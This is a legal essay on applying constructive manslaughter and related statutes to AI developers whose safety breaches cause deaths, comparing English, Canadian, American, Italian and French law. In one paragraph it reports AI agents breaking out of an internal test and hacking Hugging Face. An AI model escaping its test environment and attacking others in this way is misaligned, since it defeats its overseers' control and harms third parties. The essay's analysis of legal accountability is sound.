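# Constructive manslaughter as a model for punishing AI developers whose safety breaches cause death

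## What constructive manslaughter is and why it is considered for AI developers

A person commits constructive manslaughter, also called unlawful act manslaughter in English law, when they cause a death by committing another, lesser offence, without intending to kill or seriously injure anyone. The offence developed around street crimes such as assault, and legislatures have since created similar offences for unsafe workplaces and roads. California now imposes safety duties on companies that train the most capable AI models, so a legislature could in principle make such a company criminally liable for a death it causes by breaching its duty.

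A factory accident illustrates the offence. Regulations require a guard over the blades of a cutting machine, but the manager takes it off because it slows the work. The machine runs without it for weeks. Then a worker slips, falls against the blades and dies, though nobody wanted this to happen.

A criminal lawyer would divide the event into conduct, result, causation and fault. The conduct is running the machine without its guard, and the result is the death. Causation links the two and requires at least that the death would not have happened without the breach, which is called but-for causation. Fault is the blameworthy state of mind or carelessness behind the conduct, and it ranges from negligence (the manager never thought about the danger but should have) to intention. Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners'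 guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains. Some offences, known as strict-liability offences, do not require fault. Stephen Garvey's *Versari Crimes* (2022) defines a strict-liability crime as one with at least one element for which the state requires no culpability, not even negligence. Safety regulations often work this way. Under such a rule, the company is guilty because the machine ran unguarded, whatever anyone knew.

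The same facts could support several different cases against the manager or the company.

In a prosecution for constructive manslaughter, the unguarded machine is the underlying breach on which liability for the death is based. Prosecutors must prove the breach, including any fault it requires, and that it caused the death. They need not prove that the manager foresaw a death. The mental element concerns the accused's physical act and not its consequence, which *Involuntary manslaughter in Commonwealth Law* (2018) describes as a peculiar feature of manslaughter. English law adds some further requirements. According to *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, the prosecution must prove that the act was intentional and unlawful, and that all sober and reasonable people would inevitably realise it exposed the victim to at least some risk of harm. That harm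 need not be death. An omission is not enough, which makes the offence awkward to apply to AI, where many of the duties are duties to act.

Gross negligence manslaughter does not require a breach of regulations. Parsons, in *Unlawful act manslaughter*, gives the example of a train driver who runs through two stop signals and causes a fatal collision. Driving a train is lawful, but the driver did it badly enough to commit a crime. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* lists a duty of care to the person who died, a breach of that duty by act or omission, causation, and negligence bad enough to count as a crime. The courts also require that the breach carried a serious and obvious risk of death, and that this risk was reasonably foreseeable. The prosecutor of the factory manager would therefore have to prove something much worse than a breach of the regulation.

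An endangerment offence is complete when a breach creates a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. An inspector who found people working beside bare blades on the first morning would already have a case. A civil penalty is milder still. A public authority recovers a sum of money in a civil action, with no conviction and no prison.

### The maxim behind the offence

The idea that a wrongdoer is responsible for everything that follows from the wrong began in the medieval church. Around 1222 Raymond of Penyafort, a canon lawyer, started a manual for priests hearing confessions. Later writers drew from its section on homicide the maxim *versari in re illicita*, which in full holds anyone engaged in something unlawful responsible for all its consequences. Some forty years later Thomas Aquinas similarly held that a man who kills by accident is innocent if he was doing something lawful with due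 care, but not if he was doing something unlawful. Garvey traces the doctrine's route into English law through Henry de Bracton, a cleric and lawyer whose treatise of about 1235 imputes liability to someone who throws a stone towards a place where people usually pass. The doctrine passed from Bracton to the English treatise writers Coke, Hale and Blackstone, and from them to American judges. The actual history is less tidy, and Garvey concedes that Bracton may not have held the strict version of the doctrine.

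The maxim survives in the American rule that a death caused by a misdemeanour can be manslaughter, and in the harsher felony-murder rule. Garvey's example is Jonathan Stamp, who robbed a California business in 1965. Stamp made the owner, a sixty-year-old with heart disease, lie on the floor, and the owner died of a heart attack soon after the robbers left. California convicted Stamp of murder. Garvey asks the reader to assume that neither Stamp nor any reasonable person would have seen a risk of death. Most modern theorists would then say that Stamp deserves punishment for the robbery but nothing extra for the death, because he was not culpable for it. Raymond's answer, roughly, is that Stamp could have avoided all of it by not robbing anyone.

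That answer has some force against a robber, who knows that robbery is a crime, but less against a company that misreads a vague safety rule and believes it has complied. How well the maxim applies to AI therefore depends a good deal on which breaches count and what the company knew when it committed them.

### The companies and their duties

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and is subject to laws written for them. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document saying how the company will assess and limit severe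 risks from its models. The law covers risks of a particular size, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people after a model has given expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

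A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or to report an incident, therefore breaks the law in California. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is civil and capped at $1 million per violation. Deaths can affect the amount, which depends on the severity of the violation, but they cannot raise it above the cap or turn it into a conviction. California law thus already defines the underlying breach but attaches no homicide offence to it.

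### Why ordinary homicide law reaches developers badly

Florida prosecutors are testing how far existing criminal law applies to AI developers. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that, according to chat logs, the accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT in the hours and minutes before the attack when the campus was busiest and how many victims it takes to get media attention. A year later the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman called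 the shooting a tragedy and said the company bore no responsibility, according to Fortune (2026).

Intent is the obvious obstacle to charging an AI developer with murder or with aiding a killing. Murder in England requires an intent to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, and no one suggests that an AI company wants its users to shoot people. Florida's theory is that OpenAI may have aided and abetted the gunman, but American law generally requires an aider to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions to illustrate this requirement. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution ads so that they would pass moderation, and several of its officers were found guilty or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service it gave everyone,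 and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. Providing a general-purpose chatbot looks much more like what FedEx did than what Backpage did.

Prosecutors can allege a lower level of fault, such as recklessness or criminal negligence, but they then have trouble proving foresight. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in the fuel tank of a Pinto killed three people. The prosecution argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. AI makes foresight harder to prove because developers often cannot predict what their models will do. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) likewise attributes the difficulty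 of determining who is criminally liable for automated vehicles to the characteristics of modern AI.

A guilty mind can also be harder to find in a large organisation. Suppose one engineer knows that a model failed a safety test, another team knows that a safeguard is switched off, and the executive who approves the release knows neither fact. The company as a whole had all the information, but perhaps nobody in it had a guilty mind. Florida subpoenaed OpenAI for organisation charts on three separate dates and two years of policies on threats of violence, which looks like an attempt to find the person who knew. Britain has an offence meant to ease this problem. Under the section quoted in the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Prosecutors don't have to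 identify a single culprit, but they must still prove a gross breach in which senior management played a substantial part.

The AI system cannot be held criminally liable itself, because it is not a legal person. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), by a former Australian policy adviser who worked on workplace manslaughter laws, gives an example. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A human who did this would have committed several crimes. But American law attributes the acts of employees to a company, English law attributes the acts of senior managers, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

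Constructive manslaughter looks attractive against this background because prosecutors would no longer need to prove that an executive foresaw the death, only that the company broke a safety duty and that a death resulted. They would still need to prove a breach, which may be hard to find in the Florida case. Uthmeier says the gunman's questions should have prompted a warning to the police, but SB 53 would not obviously have required one even if it had applied. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers such things as stolen model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm, and one user planning a shooting does not fit comfortably into any of these categories.

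### Three answers

One answer is to punish deaths caused by breaches. Supporters can argue that a conviction describes the wrong accurately, and that a fine for late paperwork is an inadequate response to a death. A criminal court can also withdraw a model or put a company on probation, which a damages award cannot do. Uthmeier's proposal of September 2026 is similar. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the owners, controllers and distributors of an AI product would be liable when the product takes part in a crime. However, this liability is based on what the chatbot did rather than on a duty the company broke, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not specify how much knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to show. Slabe's proposal,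 an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, also applies only after harm has occurred. Any offence of this kind faces serious objections. Two companies can commit the same breach and, by chance, only one of the breaches may lead to a death. It may also be impossible to prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented the death. And a law that applies only after someone dies would come too late if the first death happened alongside ten thousand others.

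Punishing the danger itself avoids waiting for a death, and Italy's 2026 offence is of this kind. Companies that take the same risk are treated the same, and prosecutors don't have to prove what caused a death. They do have to prove the danger, which may be harder for AI. Any juror can see that bare blades are dangerous, but experts may disagree about whether an untested model was dangerous on the day of its release. A broad offence could catch companies that did nothing very risky, and a narrow one might catch hardly anyone. It is also uncomfortable to treat a breach that killed people exactly like one that didn't. A two-tier offence is meant to address this by punishing the breach or the danger in any case and raising the penalty if someone dies.

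The remaining option is to rely on damages and regulatory fines. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already covers AI developers by default, as Lawfare points out. It can also build on a breach, since for some well-defined duties breaking the statute is itself proof of negligence, as another Lawfare article explains. This route compensates victims, which punishment mostly does not, and it spares careful companies the stigma of a criminal trial. But it depends on victims choosing to sue, and the fines can be small. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the July attack but partnered with it to repair the damage. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe the framework duties. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that the prospect of being sued can discourage developers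 from investigating and disclosing new risks. That does not favour prosecution, though, because the prospect of a manslaughter charge could well discourage them more.

Hardly anyone has applied constructive manslaughter by name to AI developers. CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* comes fairly close. It asks whether a Canadian company could be criminally liable for a death caused by its AI, but has to take its example from a science-fiction film. Most of the relevant experience comes from older fields such as factories, building sites and roads, and anyone drafting the offence for AI has to adapt that experience.

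## How courts build manslaughter on a lesser offence

English judges, rather than Parliament, created constructive manslaughter. In *R v Goodfellow* (1986), Lord Lane, then Lord Chief Justice, set out the usual questions for the jury, which the Court of Appeal repeated in *R v Grey* (2024). The jury must decide whether the act was intentional, unlawful and dangerous, and whether it caused the death. As Parsons explains, Goodfellow owed rent and wanted the council to rehouse him. He doused his living room with petrol and set it alight, planning to rescue the people in the house, but three of them died. Although he had not wanted anyone to get hurt, his act met the test because he set the fire intentionally, arson is a crime, anyone could see the danger, and the fire caused the deaths.

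The answers come out much less neatly for a company that skips a safety test before releasing an AI model.

### The act must be a crime

In the early nineteenth century, a civil wrong was enough to support a manslaughter conviction. *Unlawful and Dangerous*, a comparison of English, Australian and Canadian law, gives the example of Fenton, who was convicted in 1830 on the basis of a trespass to property. English courts had abandoned that position by 1883, and the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) that the unlawful act must be a crime. This requirement alone would defeat a prosecution built on a law like California's SB 53, whose penalties are civil, because even a flagrant breach would not supply the underlying crime.

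The underlying crime need not be violent. Assault and battery are the most common, but English prosecutors have also used arson, burglary, theft and the unauthorised administration of a prescription-only medicine. Parsons discusses the textbook writer Wilson's example of a thief who takes a ladder just as a roofer is about to climb down it, and objects to calling a simple thief a manslaughterer. Still, this part of the test does not rule out an offence merely because it appears in a regulatory statute.

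Prosecutors must prove every element of the underlying crime, including its mental element. In *R v Lamb* (1967), Lamb pointed a revolver at his best friend as a joke and pulled the trigger, killing him. Neither of the two bullets in the cylinder was opposite the barrel, and the men did not understand that the cylinder turns before the hammer falls. The friend also thought it was a joke and did not expect violence, and Lamb did not mean him to. There was therefore no assault on which to base a manslaughter conviction.

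At Auriol Grey's manslaughter trial, neither the judge nor counsel on either side identified the lesser offence on which the charge depended. Grey, who has cerebral palsy and has lost half her field of vision, met Celia Ward, a 77-year-old cyclist, on a pavement in Huntingdon in October 2020. She waved an arm, swore at Ward and kept walking towards her. Ward fell into the road, where a car killed her. The jury convicted Grey, and the judge sentenced her to three years in prison. On appeal, the prosecution suggested common assault as the lesser offence. This required proof that Ward expected immediate violence, and that Grey intended this or knowingly took an unreasonable risk of it. The jury had considered neither point, and the prosecution's case was only that Ward "perhaps" expected a blow. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and said it was inconceivable that anyone would have charged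 Grey with assault if Ward had lived.

The same thing could easily happen after an AI disaster, where prosecutors would start with the deaths and then look for a breach to attach them to. According to Solicitors Journal's *R v Mahek Bukhari*, the manual for English trial judges used to call it "desirable" to specify the underlying crime, but since the *Grey* judgment it has called this "vital".

### Danger that any reasonable person would see

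Under *R v Church* (1966), whether an act is dangerous depends on what sober and reasonable people would recognise, not on what the accused recognised. In *DPP v Newbury*, two youths threw part of a paving stone off a bridge into the path of a train and killed the guard. The House of Lords upheld their manslaughter convictions without requiring proof that either had foreseen harm to anyone.

The imaginary bystander's knowledge is limited, however. In *R v Dawson* (1985), robbers frightened a petrol-station attendant with a replica gun, and he died of a heart attack. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have ignored his heart condition, because no bystander could have known about it. In *R v Watson* (1989), the same court allowed the bystander to know whatever burglars had learned about a frail old man while they were in his house. The danger in an AI model is at least as hard to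 see as a heart condition. If courts applied these cases to AI developers, the bystander would have the knowledge needed to convict a company that had seen alarming results in its safety tests, but not a company that had run no tests.

The closest English parallel to the release of an AI model is probably the case of Bernard Rebelo, who sold slimming pills online. He imported barrels of dinitrophenol (DNP), an industrial chemical, from China, put it into capsules at home and sold them as a food supplement. He knew that DNP had killed people, and he disguised his business from the authorities. In April 2015 Eloise Parry, a 21-year-old student with bulimia, took eight of the capsules within a few hours and died. A jury convicted Rebelo of unlawful act manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter and the food-safety offence of placing unsafe food on the market.

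According to *Regina v Rebelo* (2021), the Court of Appeal had quashed Rebelo's conviction for unlawful act manslaughter two years earlier because placing unsafe food on the market was not, of itself, a dangerous act. The judges compared it to the supply of heroin in *Kennedy*, where the buyer had injected himself. A second jury then convicted Rebelo of gross negligence manslaughter, and he received seven years. But if selling an industrial poison as food is not a dangerous act, it is hard to see how putting a chatbot on the market could be. *Unlawful and Dangerous* quotes a similar remark by the criminal lawyer Smith that the crime of carrying an offensive weapon will seldom support manslaughter, because death generally results from what someone then does with the weapon.

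The parallel is weaker for AI agents, which can act without a person directing each step. Parry's death depended on her decision to swallow the capsules, but an agent, once released, could attack a hospital's computers, for example, without anyone making a further decision. A court could distinguish Rebelo's case on that ground.

### Careless acts and failures to act

Much of safety law punishes people for doing ordinary things badly. The House of Lords considered one such law, against dangerous driving, in *Andrews v DPP* (1937). Andrews had struck and killed a pedestrian while overtaking a car. The trial judge at one point suggested to the jury that killing someone by dangerous driving was automatically manslaughter. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Andrews v. DPP*, the Lords said this was wrong but upheld the conviction because the judge had gone on to require a very high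 degree of negligence. Driving is lawful, and constructive manslaughter does not extend to what Lord Atkin called a lawful act done "with a degree of negligence that the legislature makes criminal".

Two later convictions nevertheless rested on regulatory statutes. In *R v Andrews* (2002), which concerned a different Andrews, the accused injected a woman with insulin, with her consent, and she died. His underlying crime was administering a prescription-only medicine contrary to the Medicines Act 1968, an offence that requires no carelessness or other fault. In *R v Meeking* (2012), Caroline Meeking was arguing with her husband as he drove at about 60 miles per hour, and she pulled on the handbrake. The car spun into an oncoming vehicle and he died. Her underlying crime was intentionally interfering with a motor vehicle where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

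The court upheld Meeking's conviction, but Police Professional's *Criminal Law Week* (2013) reports that the judges thought gross negligence manslaughter would have been the more natural charge. They would be concerned if prosecutors used the vehicle offence to secure a manslaughter conviction for negligence that was less than gross. A court would probably have the same concern about an AI safety offence.

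These two convictions seem to fall outside the 1937 rule because the conduct would have been unlawful however carefully the accused had acted. Driving is lawful when done carefully, but an unqualified person may not inject someone with prescription insulin even with great care, and there is no careful way to pull on another driver's handbrake at 60 miles per hour. The wording of an AI duty could therefore decide whether breaching it can support a conviction for constructive manslaughter. Breach of a duty to test models with reasonable care looks like the driving offence and would probably not be enough. A flat prohibition on releasing a model before certain tests are complete looks more like the Medicines Act.

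Even a flat prohibition can support a constructive manslaughter charge only if the company breaks it by acting, rather than by failing to act. In *R v Lowe* (1973), a father neglected his baby daughter, who died of dehydration and malnutrition. The jury convicted him of the crime of wilful neglect, and the trial judge had told them that a manslaughter conviction must follow. The Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction. In its view, manslaughter is a proper charge when someone strikes a child and the child dies, but it should not follow inevitably from a failure to act, even a deliberate one. *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission* concludes that after this case only gross negligence manslaughter is available for a fatal omission, and criticises the law as unnecessarily restrictive.

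Most of a frontier developer's duties raise this difficulty, because the developer usually breaks them by not doing something. A prosecutor could try to describe the breach as an act. The factory manager failed to guard the machine, but he also ran it, and a developer that leaves out a safeguard also releases the model. This works reasonably well for duties that a company must fulfil before a release, but not for a late incident report, where the only wrong is the failure to report on time. A prosecutor who relies on the release as the dangerous act must also explain why it is more dangerous than selling DNP.

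### The Law Commission's proposals of 2026

England may soon narrow the offence further. The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, made provisional proposals in June 2026. *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) proposes that the prosecution would still have to prove a crime, an objective danger of some injury, and causation, but also that the accused intended some injury or was reckless about causing it. That would reverse *Newbury*. The Commission considers it uncertain whether a strict-liability offence can currently support the charge, and proposes that it should not, which would presumably make the insulin conviction impossible. The draft test also begins with a defendant who "did an act", so omissions would apparently stay outside it.

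Requiring recklessness might protect AI developers less than one would expect. To be reckless, a person must be aware of a risk and take it unreasonably. A man who throws a punch may honestly say that he never thought about what might follow, but a developer with a safety framework has already described the risks in writing. Prosecutors could use that framework as evidence of general awareness, though they would still have to connect that awareness to the particular breach and to someone in the company. The Commission also wants a separate category of reckless manslaughter for people who knowingly and unreasonably run a risk of death or serious injury. That category would require no underlying breach, so prosecutors might not use the safety statute in the worst cases.

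The Commission would keep a third group of offences, the "specific homicide offences", outside this general scheme. Parliament created these offences, such as causing death by dangerous driving, one at a time for particular problems, and an AI offence would belong among them. The Law Commission accepts that new ones may be justified where there is a clear gap that the general law cannot fill, but urges care. Its response to a proposal on drug dealers suggests how much evidence it would want. Several academics asked for an offence of supplying drugs that cause a death, with a lower threshold for causation, and the Commission replied that it did not yet have enough evidence on how common such deaths are or on causation. Deaths caused by breaches of AI safety law would be much harder to count. Any reform will take time, since the consultation closed on 30 September 2026 and the Law Commission's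 *Law of homicide* (2026) gives 2028 as the date of the final report.

### Canada's additional fault requirement

Canada's Criminal Code contains the same offence, making it culpable homicide to cause a death "by means of an unlawful act". Canadian courts have been more willing to accept a regulatory breach as the unlawful act, but they limit the offence's reach by requiring more fault.

In *R v DeSousa* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada explained which breaches count. The accused had thrown a bottle during a fight at a New Year's Eve party, and a piece of glass injured a bystander. He was charged with unlawfully causing bodily harm, but courts apply the same reasoning to manslaughter. The underlying breach can be an offence under federal or provincial law, so a safety regulation can qualify. It cannot be an offence of absolute liability, which in Canada means one that a person commits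 even after taking every reasonable care. Canadian lawyers use "strict liability" for offences where the prosecution need not prove fault but the accused can escape liability by proving due diligence. A reasonable person must also see the act as creating a risk of bodily harm that is more than trivial or passing.

A year later, in *R v Creighton* (1993), the court divided over how much the accused should have foreseen. Marc Creighton had injected a woman with cocaine, with her consent, and she died. His underlying crime was drug trafficking. Four of the nine judges wanted the prosecution to prove that a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of death. The majority required only a foreseeable risk of bodily harm, again more than trivial or passing. All nine upheld the conviction.

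*R v Javanmardi* (2019) is the most useful of these cases for AI because the underlying breach was purely regulatory. Mitra Javanmardi, a naturopath in Quebec, gave an 84-year-old man with heart disease an intravenous injection of nutrients. The vial was contaminated and he died. Quebec did not allow naturopaths to give intravenous injections, so she had committed a strict-liability offence by giving one. An English court following the insulin case might have asked only whether the injection was dangerous, and convicted her. The Supreme Court of Canada held that where the underlying breach is a strict-liability offence, the prosecution must prove a marked departure from what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, as well as a foreseeable risk of bodily harm. The trial judge had acquitted Javanmardi after finding that she was trained to give injections and had taken proper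 precautions, and the Supreme Court restored that acquittal.

A developer in Javanmardi's position would have broken a rule about, for example, who must approve a release, while doing the safety work as well as anyone in the industry. It would be guilty of the breach but not of manslaughter. That seems right, but a marked departure from reasonable conduct is already a demanding form of negligence, so the breach makes only a modest difference. In Canada, it slightly lowers the degree of negligence that prosecutors must prove. Javanmardi was also charged with criminal negligence causing death, which requires no regulatory breach but does require a departure that is both marked and *substantial*.

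### The American misdemeanour-manslaughter rule

American courts inherited a broader version of the offence. Under the misdemeanour-manslaughter rule, a person who causes a death while committing a misdemeanour, a crime less serious than a felony, is guilty of involuntary manslaughter. Without further limits, the rule covers some absurd cases. Suppose a woman forgets to renew her driving licence, drives carefully along an icy street and kills a child who has slipped off the kerb. If driving without a valid licence is a misdemeanour, the rule makes her guilty of manslaughter, even though the lapsed licence had nothing to do with the death.

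In such cases, many courts distinguished acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting someone, from acts that are wrong only because a statute forbids them. A death during an act wrong in itself was manslaughter. Where only a statute made the act wrong, these courts also required something more, such as criminal negligence or a death that was a foreseeable result of the violation. Most AI safety duties are of the statutory kind. Filing a report on the sixteenth day instead of the fifteenth, for example, is wrong only because a rule sets the deadline. Releasing a model that the company knows will guide a stranger through making a nerve agent would be wrong in itself. The distinction is easy to apply to these two examples but hard to apply to the more likely case between them, in which a company releases a model after skipping one of several evaluations. Reasonable people will disagree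 about whether that is wrong in itself, and a criminal statute should not leave a company unsure how its conduct will be classified.

California, where SB 53 applies, still has the rule in its Penal Code, but its Supreme Court limited it in *People v Stuart* (1956). A pharmacist filled a baby's prescription from a bottle labelled sodium citrate that also contained poisonous sodium nitrite, and the baby died. The pharmacist had broken a law against selling adulterated drugs, for which innocent mistake was no excuse. The court still reversed his manslaughter conviction, because an unlawful act can support manslaughter only if the accused committed it with criminal intent or criminal negligence. So even if California made every breach of SB 53 a misdemeanour, an innocent breach would not support a manslaughter charge.

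The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, abolishes the rule that causing death through a lesser offence is manslaughter. Manslaughter under the Code generally requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Negligent homicide, a lesser crime, covers people whose failure to notice such a risk was a gross deviation from reasonable care. A jury may still hear about a broken safety rule, but only as evidence of recklessness or negligence. The drafters objected to convicting people of homicide when they were at fault only for something else, and theorists of constructive liability still debate that objection.

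North Carolina took a middle course that suits safety law better than any of these. *State v Cope* (1933) was a motoring case, but the court stated its rule for any statute or ordinance designed to protect human life or limb. If someone breaks such a law intentionally, wilfully or wantonly and a death results, the violation itself is culpable negligence, which is enough for involuntary manslaughter. If the violation is inadvertent, the prosecution must also prove recklessness about dangerous consequences.

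The same state's Supreme Court applied this to a dog owner in *State v Powell* (1994). A Winston-Salem ordinance required owners to restrain dogs left outdoors. Powell's two Rottweilers had often got loose, and one evening they attacked and killed a young man out jogging. The court treated the ordinance as a safety law and upheld Powell's conviction for involuntary manslaughter, even though his wrong was largely a failure to keep the dogs in. That would have been a serious problem for an English prosecutor after *Lowe*.

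If a frontier developer's executives know that the safety framework requires a test and release the model without it to beat a competitor, the violation is wilful under this rule. If an engineer mislabels a file and the test never runs, the violation is inadvertent, and the prosecution must also prove recklessness. A weakness of the rule is that "wilful" may mean either that the company meant to do what it did or that it knew it was breaking the law. Safety frameworks are often vague enough that a company could intend its actions without knowing they were illegal.

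### What a drafter can borrow

The English rule that transfers best to AI is the one the trial court overlooked in *Grey*. Applied to an AI company, it means that the charge should name the duty the company broke, and the prosecution should prove every element of that breach before the jury considers the death. In *Grey*, the Court of Appeal also drew a check from *Lamb*, which is to ask what offence a prosecutor might have charged if nobody had died. If the answer is "none", the criminal case probably rests entirely on the death. An AI statute can build in this check by making the breach punishable even when nobody dies.

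A drafter has two workable models for the fault requirement. North Carolina's requires a deliberate breach of a law that protects life. Canada's requires a marked departure from reasonable conduct and a risk of injury that a reasonable person would have foreseen. If a company never reads its own framework, its breach may not be deliberate, but its conduct is plainly a marked departure from what is reasonable. A drafter who wants to reach that company therefore needs something like the Canadian test.

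Several English rules would have to be removed, which only a statute can do. The statute would have to make the relevant breaches crimes or provide expressly that a civil breach is enough. It would have to cover failures to act, since otherwise most developers' duties would be irrelevant, and specify what happens when the duty is one of reasonable care. It should also replace the sober and reasonable bystander, who knows nothing about AI, with a reasonable developer who has the information the company had or should have obtained. Otherwise a company could make its release look less dangerous by not testing the model. Because of *Rebelo*, the statute would also need to state expressly that releasing a model can be a dangerous act even if someone else must use it before anyone is hurt.

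Parliament has made such exceptions before. It created separate offences of causing death by driving because juries were reluctant to convict motorists of manslaughter.

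## Statutes written for deaths caused by safety breaches

Besides the driving offences, legislatures have written offences for deaths in factories, on building sites, aboard ships and, since 2024, in self-driving cars. The drafters of these statutes could use a few words to settle the points that defeat an English manslaughter charge, such as whether a failure to act is enough.

Each statute's usefulness for AI depends largely on the kind of duty it is based on. A control duty requires an action that itself reduces danger, such as fitting a guard to a machine or applying a safeguard before releasing an AI model. An information duty requires someone to publish, record or report something, which reduces danger only if other people act on it. Most of the offences below are based on a control duty. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the main exception, and the nearest existing model for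 punishing an AI company that hides what it knows.

### Italy and France

Italian law treats the breach of a safety rule as a form of negligence. Under article 43 of the Criminal Code, an offence is negligent when the accused did not intend the result and it happened through carelessness or inexperience, or through "failure to comply with laws, regulations, orders or disciplines". Italian lawyers usually take "disciplines" to include a private firm's internal rules, so the term could arguably cover a developer's own safety framework. Consulich (2022), in *The Impact of Organisational Factor on Negligence Offences in Italy*, explains that a breach counts only if compliance with the rule could have prevented precisely the kind of harm that occurred. A careful driver with a lapsed licence who hit a child on an icy street would therefore not be negligent because of the lapse, since the rule about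 renewing licences does not exist to prevent such accidents.

Article 589 of Italy's penal code punishes anyone who negligently causes a death with six months to five years in prison. If the accused broke the rules for preventing workplace accidents, the range is two to seven years. If several people die, the judge can triple the sentence for the most serious offence, up to a limit of 15 years, according to a Senato della Repubblica paper. A company is separately liable under a 2001 decree if someone in it committed the offence in its interest or to its advantage, and its internal procedures for preventing such offences were missing or inadequate.

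The higher range may not apply when the victims are outside the workplace. In June 2009 a freight train carrying gas derailed at Viareggio, and the fire killed 32 people, many of them in their homes. Lower courts applied the higher range to the railway managers. In 2021 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that it did not apply because the deaths did not arise from a workplace risk, and the homicide charges were then time-barred. The people an AI model kills will usually be strangers to the company that trained it, so a drafter could not copy this range unchanged.

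Italian law treats a breach of workplace safety rules that causes death only as an aggravating circumstance, which a judge can offset with mitigating ones. *Modifiche al codice penale, al codice di procedura penale e altre disposizioni* (Zaratti, 2026), a bill by a member of the Chamber of Deputies, would make workplace homicide a separate offence. It keeps the range of two to seven years for most cases but raises it to between eight and twelve for an employer who had not written the required risk assessment, had not appointed a head of safety, or had not met certain obligations under the law on compulsory accident insurance. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the employer negligently caused the death by breaking an accident-prevention rule, but not that a missing risk assessment had anything to do with it. An AI law like this could add years to a sentence because the company had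 never published a safety framework, even if the death came from something no framework would have mentioned. That seems a poor way to punish a breach of an information duty.

France punishes a death more severely when the accused deliberately broke a safety rule. Under article 221-6 of the *Code pénal* (Legifrance, 2022), causing a death through carelessness, or by breaching a duty of care or safety imposed by statute or regulation, carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The maximum rises to five years and €75,000 for a "manifestly deliberate" breach of a *particular* duty of this kind. For the higher maximum to apply, the accused must have chosen to break the rule but need not have wanted or expected anyone to die. The factory manager who took the guard off the cutting machine would face the higher maximum if he knew of the regulation.

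The higher tier of the French offence might not cover a frontier developer, because it requires the breach of a particular duty. A rule requiring a guard over a blade creates such a duty, but a rule requiring a safe factory is too general. California's requirement that a large developer comply with its own framework falls between the two, because the statute creates the duty but the company writes its content. A French court might well hold that the state has to supply the content. A legislature that wanted the higher tier to cover AI developers would probably have to put specific tests and safeguards into the law itself.

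French law also distinguishes between people who cause a death directly and people who only create the situation in which it happens. Individuals in the second group are guilty only if they deliberately and manifestly breached a particular duty, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. Executives at an AI company would nearly always be in this group. The restriction does not protect companies, so a French court can convict a company of ordinary negligence while its executives go free. For both companies and individuals, it must be certain that the breach caused the death, which was a central difficulty in the trial of Air France over the 2009 crash of its Rio–Paris flight.

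In France, a convicted company faces a fine of up to five times the maximum for an individual. In the higher tier that comes to €375,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Other penalties could hurt the developer more. The court can ban it from the activity in which it committed the offence or place it under judicial supervision, and after a manifestly deliberate breach the court can also close the establishment.

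In July 2025 the French Parliament (2025) moved the most serious cases of causing death by driving into a new offence of "road homicide", partly because bereaved families objected to the word "involuntary" in the old name. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison if one listed circumstance is present, such as a manifestly deliberate breach of a particular duty, and ten years for two or more. An earlier version of the bill, printed by the Assemblée nationale, would also have turned the deliberate-breach tier of article 221-6 into a separate offence, under a heading about deaths caused by endangering others. Parliament did not adopt that part. That heading would describe the conduct of a company that knowingly skips a safety test better than "involuntary homicide" does.

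### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's statute targets the people who run companies. Asia Business Daily's *The Framework of the Serious Accident Punishment Act* describes complaints that fines under the older workplace law were low and that layers of management made it hard to hold anyone senior responsible. For example, after a fatal accident at the platform doors of Guui Station in Seoul, the company was fined only 30 million won.

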